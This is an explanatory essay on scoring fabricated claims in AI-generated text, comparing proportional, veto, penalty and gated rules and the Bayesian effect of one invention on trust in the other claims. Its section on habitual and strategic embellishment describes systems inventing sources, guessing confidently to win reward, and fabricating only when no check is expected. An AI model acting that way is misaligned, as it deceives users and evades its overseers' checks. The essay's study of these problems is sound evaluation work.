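# Should one fabricated claim discredit an otherwise accurate AI output?

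## What counts as a fabricated claim, and four ways to add claims up

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text that is mostly accurate but sometimes false. Some errors are slips, such as a wrong date, and others are inventions, such as a scientific study that nobody carried out. People who grade, train or use these systems have to decide how much one invention should count against an otherwise correct output, and the scoring rules in use differ widely in how much they penalize it.

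Suppose a school official asks an AI system to summarize the research on whether later school start times help teenagers. The summary makes 20 claims, and 19 of them are true. The other claim is that a trial of later start times in 14 schools raised exam grades. The summary names the trial's authors and journal, but the trial does not exist.

The case is hypothetical but realistic. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they gave, even when they had real search results. Fabrications can be much rarer. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), Liu, Jin and colleagues asked three recent chatbots clinical questions and matched 7,676 citations to real studies. Only 23 citations led to no real publication, all from one chatbot.

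### Claims, errors and inventions

Scoring begins with splitting the text into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be judged true or false on their own, such as "the trial ran in 14 schools". Whole sentences are too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. An LLM usually does the splitting. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), for example, a model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns with names, restores missing dates and causal links, adds context and then checks that each statement is verifiable. A verifier, either a person or another model, then judges each claim.

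Claims can fail in several ways:

- An honest error is a false claim that has a basis. The summary dates a real 2016 survey to 2018.
- An unsupported claim is one for which the verifier finds no evidence. It may still be true. The summary remarks that most parents welcome a later start, and no source confirms or refutes it.
- A fabrication is a false claim that the system presents as known or sourced when it had no basis for it. The 14-school trial is one.
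- Embellishment means adding unfounded detail that makes an output look better. The summary calls a real survey "nationally representative" when nothing in the source says so.

These categories overlap. An invented trial is a fabrication, and it is usually embellishment as well, because a named study makes a summary look better researched.

Under this definition, a claim is fabricated if the system had no basis for it, regardless of intent, even though the word "fabrication" suggests a liar. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) argues that AI falsehoods differ from human misinformation because they can arise without any intent to deceive. Rules for human research also separate invention from error. The US health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (HHS, 2024) covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but misconduct "does not include honest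 error or differences of opinion" (quoted in the newsletter Report on Research Compliance, 2024).

Errors and fabrications are hard to tell apart in practice. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about LLMs and found 13 fabricated references. Nine were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning they combined pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. One took the name of a real method and attached it to different authors, a different title and a different conference. İlter counted a real, identifiable paper with an altered title or author name as an error, and a chimera as a fabrication, but the two differ by degree.

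Real sources raise a similar difficulty. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) ranks a citation as most severe when its details are all correct but the source does not support the claim. The system may have misread the source, which is an honest error, or it may have made up a finding and cited a convenient paper for it. Readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

One way to test whether a model had a basis for a claim is to ask the question again in different words. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, do this with questions that a model got wrong, adding no hints. If the model answers any version correctly, it had access to the knowledge and misapplied it. If it answers every version confidently but wrongly, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rephrasings were enough for fairly stable labels. The test is a useful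 but imperfect proxy for "no basis", because one more rephrasing could always bring out the right answer. It also needs a question with a known right answer, which is missing when a model invents a trial in the middle of a long summary.

Most automatic metrics ignore these distinctions. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and gives credit only for supported ones. The metric in *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives zero both to unsupported claims and to claims the judge is uncertain about. Under either scheme, the wrong survey date and the invented trial score the same. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and concluded that most measure a single undifferentiated error rate.

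This matters because fabrications are a minority of the errors such metrics catch. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark every error in 4,000 answers that one Arabic-language model gave to factual questions. Of the 2,419 faulty passages, 58.9% stated a wrong fact, 27.4% had faulty evidence or grounding, and 11.1% were fabrications. Even human experts and reviewers agreed less on the detailed type of an error (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether an answer contained one (0.92).

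Automatic detectors can also report fabrications that don't exist. An earlier version of İlter's audit reported that 17.0% of the citations were "phantoms", but the corrected rate was 0.14%. The old software had garbled references while reading them from PDF files, and none of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. Any rule that punishes fabrication severely will also punish claims that its verifier wrongly flags in this way.

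### Four rules for adding claims up

An aggregation rule turns verdicts on single claims into one score or decision for the whole output. Four rules cover most of the options.

Proportional scoring measures the share of claims that are true, so the school summary gets 19/20, or 95%. Min and colleagues chose this kind of score because the strictest alternative gave zero both to a biography with 66.7% of its facts supported and to one with 10%, although the first was plainly better. Proportional scoring gives every claim the same weight, whether or not it is material, meaning that its truth affects the conclusion or decision the output serves. It also rewards padding, since adding 20 true but pointless claims to the summary would raise its score to 97.5%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that removing irrelevant claims lowered the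 measured precision of models that answer at length by 4 to 15 percentage points.

Veto scoring gives an output zero if it contains any false claim, so the summary scores zero. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) reports a rate of this type, which counts every answer with at least one claim that is contradicted or lacks evidence. Bekhouche and colleagues also labeled whole answers this way. When asked which chapter of the Quran has two places for prostration, the model named the right chapter and the right first verse but gave verse 29 instead of 77 for the second, and they labeled the entire answer a hallucination. For another Arabic benchmark, described in *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) instead label an answer "no hallucination" if its main point is correct, and record any false detail separately.

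Proportional scoring corresponds to the claim-level error rate, which is the share of all claims that are false. Veto scoring corresponds to the response-level error rate, which is the share of outputs that contain at least one false claim. These rates are easy to confuse. If a system writes 100 summaries like the one for the school official, its claim-level error rate is 5% and its response-level error rate is 100%.

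Penalty scoring gives a point for each true claim and takes away a fixed number of points for each false one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to set the penalty. The grader tells the system to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and the system loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 90%, that is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. Abstaining, by saying "I don't know" or leaving a claim out, earns zero. A system that is right with probability *p* earns an average of *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 points by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.9. At 95% confidence it gains half a point on average, and at 80% it loses one point. The proposal was meant for single questions, but applying the same penalty to each claim in the summary gives a score of (19 − 9)/20, or 50%.

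A gate is a condition attached to another rule. It sets all or part of the score to zero when the verifier finds a listed fault, such as a fabricated source. Suppose a grader uses proportional scoring with a gate that zeroes the whole output if a fabricated source supports the main conclusion, and otherwise zeroes only the paragraph that contains the source. If the official's summary relies on the invented trial to conclude that later starts raise grades, the score is zero. If the trial only supports a side point in a paragraph of five claims, the other 15 claims keep their points and the score is 75%.

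The table shows what each rule gives the summary, depending on what its one false claim is.

| Rule | Wrong date for a real survey | Invented study, side point | Invented study, main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Veto | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty (9 points) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gate | 95% | 75% | 0% |

Only the gate accounts for the kind of falsehood and its place in the argument. It requires a verifier who can recognize a fabrication and judge what is material, and both are harder than spotting a false claim.

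How the text is split into claims also matters. The example treats the invented trial as one claim, but a splitter might well extract three, namely that the trial took place, that it covered 14 schools and that grades rose. The proportional score then drops to 19/22, about 86%, and the penalty score to (19 − 27)/22, about −36%. The veto score stays at zero however finely the text is split.

### Grading, belief and deterrence

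Saying that one fabrication "discredits" an output can be a judgment about the grade the output deserves, advice about how much to trust the other 19 claims, or a call for a consequence that will make the system or its developer behave differently next time.

A grade describes the output as it stands, and a grader who has checked all 20 claims knows exactly what is wrong with it. The official, who has looked up one study and found that it does not exist, has to estimate whether the other 19 claims are true. The legal maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" is one answer to the question of what the official should believe.

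İlter's audit gives a feel for the size of the effect, at least for published papers. Fabricated references clustered: 46 of the 50 papers had none, and two papers held 11 of the 13. Four papers contained at least one. Set aside one fabricated reference from each, and 9 of the remaining 866 references were fabricated as well, about 1%. That is roughly seven times the overall rate of 0.14%, so finding one invention was good reason to check the rest of the list. Yet about 99% of those other references were not fabrications. (The audit tested whether the cited works exist and did not test whether they support what the papers say.)

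Deterrence concerns future outputs. It depends on whether inventing a study is worthwhile given the chance that someone notices, and on the penalty for inventing another. Marginal deterrence is the extra expected penalty that a rule imposes for one more fabrication, given those already made. Once a veto has brought the summary's score to zero, a second invented trial can't lower it further, whereas penalty scoring takes off another nine points.

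A grader, an official and a developer can reach different answers about the same summary. If the invented trial supports only a side point, a grader may reasonably give 75% or 95%. The official may strike out the trial, check the claims that matter most and use the rest. The developer may still want to give the output zero in training, so that the next model isn't rewarded for inventing a study. If the main conclusion depends on the trial, the official should drop that conclusion, even if the other 19 claims are all correct. If the official throws away the whole summary without telling anyone, the response is harsh but doesn't deter fabrication, because the people who train the system never hear about it.

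### Habitual and strategic embellishment

What deters embellishment depends on its cause. A system that embellishes habitually adds impressive detail because such outputs scored well during training, and it does so whether or not anyone will check. Kalai and colleagues explain confident guessing in the same way. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

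Wordiness may partly explain why models add false details to otherwise correct answers. Alansari and Luqman compared 17 models and found that some with longer answers, such as Claude Opus at about 25 words, did this more often than GPT-5 at about 8 words. But length doesn't fully explain the difference, since Grok 4 had the highest rate at about 14 words.

Strategic embellishment depends on what someone will check or reward. For example, a system might invent a study if it expected no one to check, but not if it expected an audit.

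To help tell the two apart, an evaluator could give a system the same requests twice, once with a notice that a librarian will look up every source and once without. If the system invents studies at the same rate both times, the embellishment looks habitual, and the remedy is to change what training rewards. If it invents them only without the notice, it is responding to the check, and the remedy has to include checks it cannot predict. A lower rate with the notice is not conclusive on its own, because the warning may also make the system more careful with its sources. The evidence would be stronger if the system began inventing things the librarian does not check, such as quotations from interviews.

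## What each rule reports about the same outputs

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers usually leave the work to software. A factuality metric scores a long answer in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the atomic claims from the answer.
2. A search tool retrieves evidence about each claim, from the web or from a reference work such as Wikipedia.
3. The verifier compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
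4. An aggregation rule turns the labels into a score.

Most published metrics use proportional scoring in the last step. If the evidence supports *S* of an answer's *T* claims, the answer's precision is *S*/*T*, which is 95% for the school summary.

Precision alone favors answers with few claims, since a summary whose only claim is true would score 100%. Many researchers therefore add a measure of how much the answer covers. Recall at *K* is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the number of supported claims that the grader expects from a full answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either one is low. With *K* set to 20, the school summary scores 95% on precision, recall and F1@20. A summary with five claims, all true, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%, so its F1@20 is 40%.

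F1@K penalizes an invented claim only slightly. If the system had left out the fake trial and kept the other 19 claims, the summary's F1@20 would have been 97.4%, only 2.4 points higher than it was with the trial included.

### Three metrics and their weak points

Three metrics made this kind of scoring standard for long answers. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) extracts claims in a way that works for biographies but not for other subjects. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to other topics. It rewrites claims to clarify vague references such as "the study", then drops claims irrelevant to the question. That last step also removed many claims worth checking, a criticism that led to VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024). VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each one.

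In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a study that retrained models with five methods meant to improve factuality, and found almost no gain over the untrained model. They also examined the metrics, including VeriScore, which counts any supported claim, even one that is off topic or repeats an earlier claim. Filtering out irrelevant claims cut the precision of long answers by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. These drops are upper estimates because the filter was too strict. In a human check, only 55% of the claims it removed were irrelevant.

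Other choices changed the scores even more. Checking the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Changing *K* shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Even the first step, extracting claims, was unstable. In two runs on the same answers, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

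Precision should be reported with recall, because a model can rank highest on precision while saying very little. One of the retrained models had learned to answer in a sentence or a single word, and its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average. It had the highest precision of the six models, at 37%, but a recall of 2%.

### From false claims to flawed outputs

A veto starts from the same labels but counts flawed outputs instead of false claims. The two counts are linked by a simple formula, at least in the easiest case. Suppose that each claim has a probability *p* of being false, and that claims are independent, meaning that one false claim makes the others no more or less likely to be false. The chance that a given claim is true is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* claims in an output are true is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the response-level error rate is:

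1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of claims are false, 18% of outputs with 20 claims and 63% of outputs with 100 claims contain at least one error. The developer of a system that writes 100-claim reports could truthfully say that 99% of its claims are accurate or that most of its reports contain an error.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A system that misreads one source may make three false claims based on it, and it may get most of an answer wrong on a topic it handles poorly. Errors then cluster in a few outputs, and the response-level rate falls below the formula's prediction. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would produce, which raises the rate above the prediction.

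The table shows how much this matters for 100 summaries of 20 claims each, where 100 of the 2,000 claims are false. The penalty is nine points, as before.

| How the 100 false claims fall | Average proportional score | Average penalty score | Summaries that pass a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in every summary | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Independently | 95% | 50% | 36% |
| All in five summaries | 95% | 50% | 95% |

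Proportional and penalty scores depend only on how many claims are false. The veto also depends on how the false claims are spread across outputs, so two systems with the same accuracy per claim can have very different pass rates.

Variation in length has a similar effect to clustering. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, errors are independent, and half the outputs have 2 claims while half have 38, for an average of 20. About 10% of the short outputs and 86% of the long ones contain an error, or 48% overall, compared with 64% if every output had 20 claims. Putting the average length into the formula therefore tends to overstate the response-level rate.

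### A test on legal questions

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both rates for eight systems, along with the number of claims per answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant passages before it answers. Each system combined one of two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) or E5 (which matches meaning), with one of four language models, all now old. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 about a national civil code in French. A claim counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

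The table gives six of the 16 results. The last column applies the independence formula to the average number of claims.

| Law and system | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| GDPR, BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| GDPR, E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| GDPR, E5 + Llama 3 | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% |
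| Civil code, BM25 + GPT-5 | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 9% |
| Civil code, BM25 + Llama 3 | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% | 70% |

The formula overestimates the figure in 15 of the 16 cases. It is close for the most accurate systems and far off for the weakest, where errors cluster more. Some of the gap comes from uneven answer lengths.

The two rules also rank the systems differently. On the GDPR questions, GPT-4 with keyword search made fewer errors per claim than Mixtral with E5 (2.9% against 4.7%), so it ranks higher under proportional scoring. But its answers were more than twice as long, and more of them contained an error (30.9% against 21.5%), so Mixtral ranks higher under a veto. A lawyer with time to check every claim would probably prefer the longer answers, which are more accurate per claim, while someone who plans to use an answer unchecked has reason to prefer the shorter ones.

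Das and colleagues also counted the bad claims in each answer. Their figures for all eight systems and both laws add up to 654 flawed answers out of 2,536. Of the flawed answers, 397 (61%) had one bad claim, 151 had two, and 106 had three or more, with nine in the worst answer. Most flawed answers were like the school summary, with one problem in an otherwise supported text. But the 106 answers with three or more bad claims, about 4% of all answers, contained 36% of the bad claims.

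The researchers repeated the test for six of the systems on 142 questions that a legal expert wrote separately. Answer-level rates again varied widely, from 4% to 42%. Their paper also gives "strict" rates that are supposed to count only contradicted claims. These are hard to interpret because some are higher than the ordinary rates, which should include every contradicted claim.

### OpenAI's paired figures

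AI companies sometimes publish both rates for their own models, usually in a system card, which is a report on a model's safety tests. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for errors in the responses. The claim-level rate counts claims with minor or major errors, while the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error.

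The first three columns of figures below are OpenAI's. The last is what the formula would predict for errors of any size.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

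For the thinking version of GPT-5, the two published rates are almost equal, although each response contains seven or eight claims. This may be because most of its errors were minor and so didn't count toward the response-level rate, because errors clustered in a few responses, or because a few long responses contained most of the claims.

A hundred responses would contain about 750 claims, 34 of them incorrect. If every error were major, all 34 would have to fit into fewer than five responses, at about seven errors each. Those responses would be almost entirely wrong or much longer than average. It's more likely that many of the errors were minor. If errors were independent, the published rates would imply that about one in seven was major. For o3, an earlier reasoning model, the same calculation gives about one in five.

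That difference could explain why GPT-5 thinking's improvement over o3 looks larger at the response level (78% fewer responses with a major error) than at the claim level (65% fewer incorrect claims). Training may have removed serious errors faster than trivial ones. The same pattern would appear if errors had become more concentrated in fewer responses, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to distinguish the two explanations.

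With GPT-5.4, the gap ran the other way. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Severity can't explain this gap, because both figures cover errors of every size. There are at least three other possibilities:

- Most responses to these prompts may have contained several errors, so that removing a third of the errors still left many responses with at least one. For example, if responses had 30 independent claims and the claim-level rate fell from 5% to 3.35%, the response-level rate would fall from 79% to 64%, a drop of about 18%.
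- GPT-5.4 may have written longer responses. If errors were rare, about 22% more claims per response would be enough to produce the gap.
- The improvement may have come mostly in the worst responses. A response that goes from five errors to two has improved a lot, but it still fails a veto.

The first explanation is plausible because earlier models had already made errors on these prompts. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of claims per response, which would help test the second explanation.

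Length seems to have mattered more for the next model. In a newsletter post about OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), karozieminski writes that a single claim from GPT-5.5 was about 23% more likely to be right than one from GPT-5.4, while the chance of any mistake in a response improved by only 3%. karozieminski attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 including more names, dates and other specifics in each answer. That may be a good trade for a reader who wants detail, but under a veto the new model shows almost no progress.

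Comparing rates across system cards is risky. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December 2025, covered GPT-5.2 and still reported both rates. The news site AIgazine gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses with a major error, and those for GPT-5 Thinking as 1.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5 Thinking had scored 4.5% and 4.8% in its own card. Since one rate fell and the other rose, the model can't simply have become better or worse. The prompts, the grader or the way it extracted claims had probably changed.

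The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gave only response-level results. 93.9% of answers had no errors when the model could search the web, and 88.0% had none when it could not. It noted that claim-level error rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims.

OpenAI has dropped the claim-level rate from its more recent system cards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cover conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, measuring whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found slightly fewer errors in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, and substantially fewer in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

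In effect, this replaces reporting both rules with reporting only the veto. That suits users who need to rely on a whole answer, but it makes progress harder to interpret. A model can lower its response-level rate by becoming more accurate or by making fewer claims, and readers can't tell which happened without a claim-level rate or a count of claims. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made a broader complaint to Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI carried out its evaluations.

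### How verifier mistakes add up

All these rates depend on the verifier, whose mistakes compound in the same way as the system's own. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and checks outputs that each contain 50 claims, all true. Under proportional scoring, the outputs average 98%, close to the correct score of 100%. Under a veto, an output passes only if the verifier accepts all 50 claims. The chance of that is 0.98^50, or 36%, so about 64% of these outputs fail. To keep wrongful failures to 5%, the verifier could wrongly reject only about one true claim in a thousand.

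Real verifiers are well short of that. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If it rejects a single claim in an output, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the rejection is wrong and a veto would fail the output by mistake.

The verifier's other mistakes let bad outputs through. If 3% of accepted claims are false and these errors are independent, an output with 20 accepted claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one falsehood. Passing a veto rule is therefore much weaker evidence that an output is flawless than it appears. The audit was small and the answers came from small models, so these figures may not hold for stronger systems.

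OpenAI's grader has a similar problem. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims in the GPT-5 tests. Staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch real errors the humans had missed, which OpenAI took as a reason to trust it. That is reassuring about missed errors, but it doesn't show how often the grader rejects true claims, and a veto is especially sensitive to that error rate.

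Verifier mistakes also cluster by subject. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support, so it is likely to reject true claims about obscure people and places more often than claims about famous ones. A veto would then repeatedly fail accurate outputs on little-documented subjects. Checking each rejected claim with a second verifier would help. If two verifiers each wrongly rejected 2% of true claims independently, both would reject the same true claim 0.04% of the time, and about 2% of the fully accurate 50-claim outputs would fail. But two verifiers that search the same web pages will often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller.

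### A veto across repeated tries

A veto can also apply to several attempts at one question. The model then passes only if it answers correctly every time, including when the tester rewords the question.

The arithmetic for claims also applies to repeated tries at a question. A model that is right 97% of the time would get through five independent tries without an error 86% of the time, since 0.97^5 is 0.86. This figure is only a rough guide, because tries at the same question are not independent and some wordings may be harder than others. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, whatever the wording, would score 97% on both one try and five. A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests that the model gets the same question right on some tries and wrong on others.

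Intermittent errors are easy to miss in testing. Suppose a system invents a trial of later school start times in one of every 20 summaries it writes on the subject. A tester who requests one summary has a 95% chance of not seeing the error. If 1,000 school officials make the same request, about 50 will receive a summary that includes the invented trial.

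## What one fabrication tells a reader about the remaining claims

The official knows that the 14-school trial does not exist but doesn't know whether the other 19 claims are true, so an aggregation rule can't help. The official has to estimate how much one known fabrication raises the probability that another claim in the same output is false.

The case for doubting the rest has three premises:

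1. The claims in an output share a cause, because one system wrote them all in response to one request.
2. A fabrication is evidence about that cause, because a process that invents things produces fabrications more often than a careful one.
3. A process that invents one thing also gets more of its other claims wrong.

If all three premises hold, the other claims become less likely to be true. But the premises don't determine how much less likely, and "false in one thing, false in everything" is right only if the drop in likelihood is very large.

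### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can quantify the drop. Suppose the summary came from either a careful process that gets 1% of its claims wrong or a fabricating process that gets 20% wrong. Before checking anything, the official thinks the careful process is 90% likely and the fabricating one 10% likely. The expected share of false claims is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%.

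The official then checks five claims, chosen without regard to how doubtful they look. The trial turns out to be false and the other four claims are true. The chance of that sequence is:

- 0.01 × 0.99^4, or 0.96%, under the careful process
- 0.20 × 0.80^4, or 8.2%, under the fabricating process

Weighting each figure by its prior probability gives 0.86% and 0.82%. The probability that the fabricating process wrote the summary is therefore 0.82/(0.82 + 0.86), or about 49%. The expected error rate of the 15 unchecked claims is now 0.49 × 20% + 0.51 × 1%, or about 10%.

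The expected error rate has more than tripled, but each unchecked claim still has about a 90% chance of being true. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. The chance that all 15 unchecked claims are true has dropped from 78% to 46%, so an official who needs all of them to be right should check further before relying on the summary.

The false claim multiplied the odds that the output came from the fabricating process by 20, because that process produces false claims 20 times as often as the other. Each true claim multiplied those odds by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, so it takes about 14 true claims to cancel out one false one.

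### When trust should collapse

The table varies the assumptions. Unless a row says otherwise, the numbers are those of the main example.

| Assumptions and checks | Probability of the fabricating process | Expected error rate of unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Main example: one of five checked claims is false | 10% → 49% | 2.9% → 10% |
| The only checked claim is false | 10% → 69% | 2.9% → 14% |
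| One of 20 checked claims in a longer report is false | 10% → 4% | 2.9% → 1.7% |
| Fabricating process gets 90% wrong; the only checked claim is false | 10% → 91% | 9.9% → 82% |
| Fabricating process gets 90% wrong; one of five is false | 10% → 0.1% | 9.9% → 1.1% |
| The two processes get 4% and 6% wrong; one of five is false | 10% → 13% | 4.2% → 4.3% |
| Well-tested system; one of five is false | 0.1% → 0.8% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
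| System already known to fabricate; one of five is false | 90% → 99% | 18% → 20% |

Trust collapses in only one row, where the bad process gets nearly everything wrong and the reader has confirmed no claims. The expected error rate cannot exceed that of the worst process the reader thinks possible. Four confirmed claims are also strong evidence against a process that is wrong 90% of the time, so if that is the bad process, a reader who checks five claims and finds one false should be more confident than before checking.

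Finding a fabrication does little to change a reader's trust in the remaining claims if the two processes that could have produced them are about equally accurate, or if the reader was already nearly sure which one did. Someone who expects chatbots to invent sources learns less from catching one doing so than someone who trusted them.

The calculation also assumes that the official's checks are right. If the official wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, for example by searching under a misspelled name, the probability that the summary came from the fabricating process rises only to about 26%, and the expected error rate to about 6%. Confirming that a study doesn't exist is therefore worthwhile before drawing conclusions about the rest of the summary.

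### Invented studies and wrong dates

The invented trial should count for more than an ordinary false claim, though it has been treated as one so far. Careful work fairly often includes a misdated survey, but it rarely includes an invented study with named authors and a journal.

Suppose 0.95% of the careful process's claims are honest errors and 0.05% are inventions, while the figures for the fabricating process are 2% and 18%. The overall error rates are still 1% and 20%. A wrong date is only about twice as likely under the fabricating process, but an invented study is 360 times as likely. If a reader checks five claims and the only false one is a wrong date, the expected error rate of the unchecked claims is 2.7%, slightly lower than before the check. If the false claim is an invented study, the rate rises to 19%.

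These numbers are made up, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them. The reader does need to tell the two kinds of error apart, which is hard when a citation combines pieces of several real publications.

The kind of error also suggests which claims to check next. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* treats bias and expertise as separate characteristics of political sources, as its title indicates, and a similar distinction helps here. If the system invented the trial because it had little information about school start times, its other claims on that subject are suspect. If it tends to add impressive detail, the official should first check other named studies and precise figures.

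### Claims with their own support

The inference applies only to claims the official believes because the summary makes them. If the official opens a cited survey and finds the same figure in it, the survey supports the claim, and the summary's reliability hardly matters. Suppose a lookup like this confirms every true claim and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. A claim with a 10% chance of being false then has about a 0.6% chance once the lookup confirms it.

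The check has to be independent, though. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) discusses a person who receives reports about coins in two boxes and later learns that one report was wrong. The person can go on believing the other report if the sources are independent, but linked reports "stand or fall together". Asking the same chatbot whether its other sources are real is closer to the linked case, because whatever led it to invent the trial may also lead it to confirm another invented source.

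### Perfect witnesses and fallible ones

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with instruments and witnesses. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) assume that an instrument is either fully reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. All reports from one instrument depend on its reliability, which is a formal version of the shared cause.

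Their model of calibration resembles a spot check. A scientist tests a dating technique on artifacts that have their dates carved into them. If the technique starts with a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one would report at random and be right half the time, two correct reports raise the probability that it is reliable to 80%, and four raise it to 94%. A single wrong report lowers it to zero, however many correct ones came before, because a reliable technique in this model never makes a mistake.

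Even in this case, which seems to support the legal maxim, the instrument's reports only stop counting as evidence. Each of the other claims goes back to the probability it had before the instrument reported it, rather than becoming false. The official would still believe that teenagers need a lot of sleep, and would go back to doubting a surprising figure about car accidents.

In the model, agreement can also count against a source. If an instrument is probably unreliable, and unreliable instruments mostly give positive reports, a second positive report can make the hypothesis less likely, because it suggests that the instrument gives positive reports whether or not the hypothesis is true. A summary in which every source supports the conclusion deserves some of the same suspicion.

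Later researchers changed what "unreliable" means, and the conclusions changed with it. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, compare four versions:

- For Bovens and Hartmann, an unreliable source is a randomizer.
- In Claveau's model, a positively biased source always gives a positive report.
- Olsson allows a continuous range, from perfect sources through randomizers to systematic liars.
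- Osimani and Landes themselves let reliable sources make random errors, and let biased ones sometimes report against their bias.

"False in everything" would be literally right only about a systematic liar, whose reports are evidence that the opposite is true. AI systems don't fit that description, because most of what they write is true. They are closer to the sources Osimani and Landes describe. If even a reliable source sometimes errs, one false report lowers trust in a source without proving it unreliable, as in the worked example.

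A reader can also become suspicious before checking anything. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that, in both the Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson models, an implausible message is evidence against its source. Someone who says the Earth is flat becomes less credible on other subjects. Fabrications by AI systems often don't raise this suspicion because they are plausible. An invented trial in 14 schools, for example, sounds like something researchers would do.

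### Do false claims cluster?

How much one fabrication should lower trust in the remaining claims depends on how much error rates vary between outputs. If every output had the same error rate and errors were independent, finding one error would not make the other claims any more likely to be false.

In the legal answers that Das and colleagues tested, an unsupported claim from GPT-5 with E5 search on the civil code appeared alongside an average of 2.5 other unsupported claims in the same answer. The average would be about 0.5 if errors fell at random across answers of the same lengths. For GPT-4 with the same search method on the GDPR, the average was about 0.2, no higher than chance. Because errors clustered in the first system but not the second, one fabrication should not lower a reader's trust in the remaining claims by the same amount for every system.

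*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) also reports that hallucinations cluster, in answers to questions about a collection of documents. Most responses had none, but those with at least one averaged four for Gemini, three for Google's NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Differences in response length may explain some of this.

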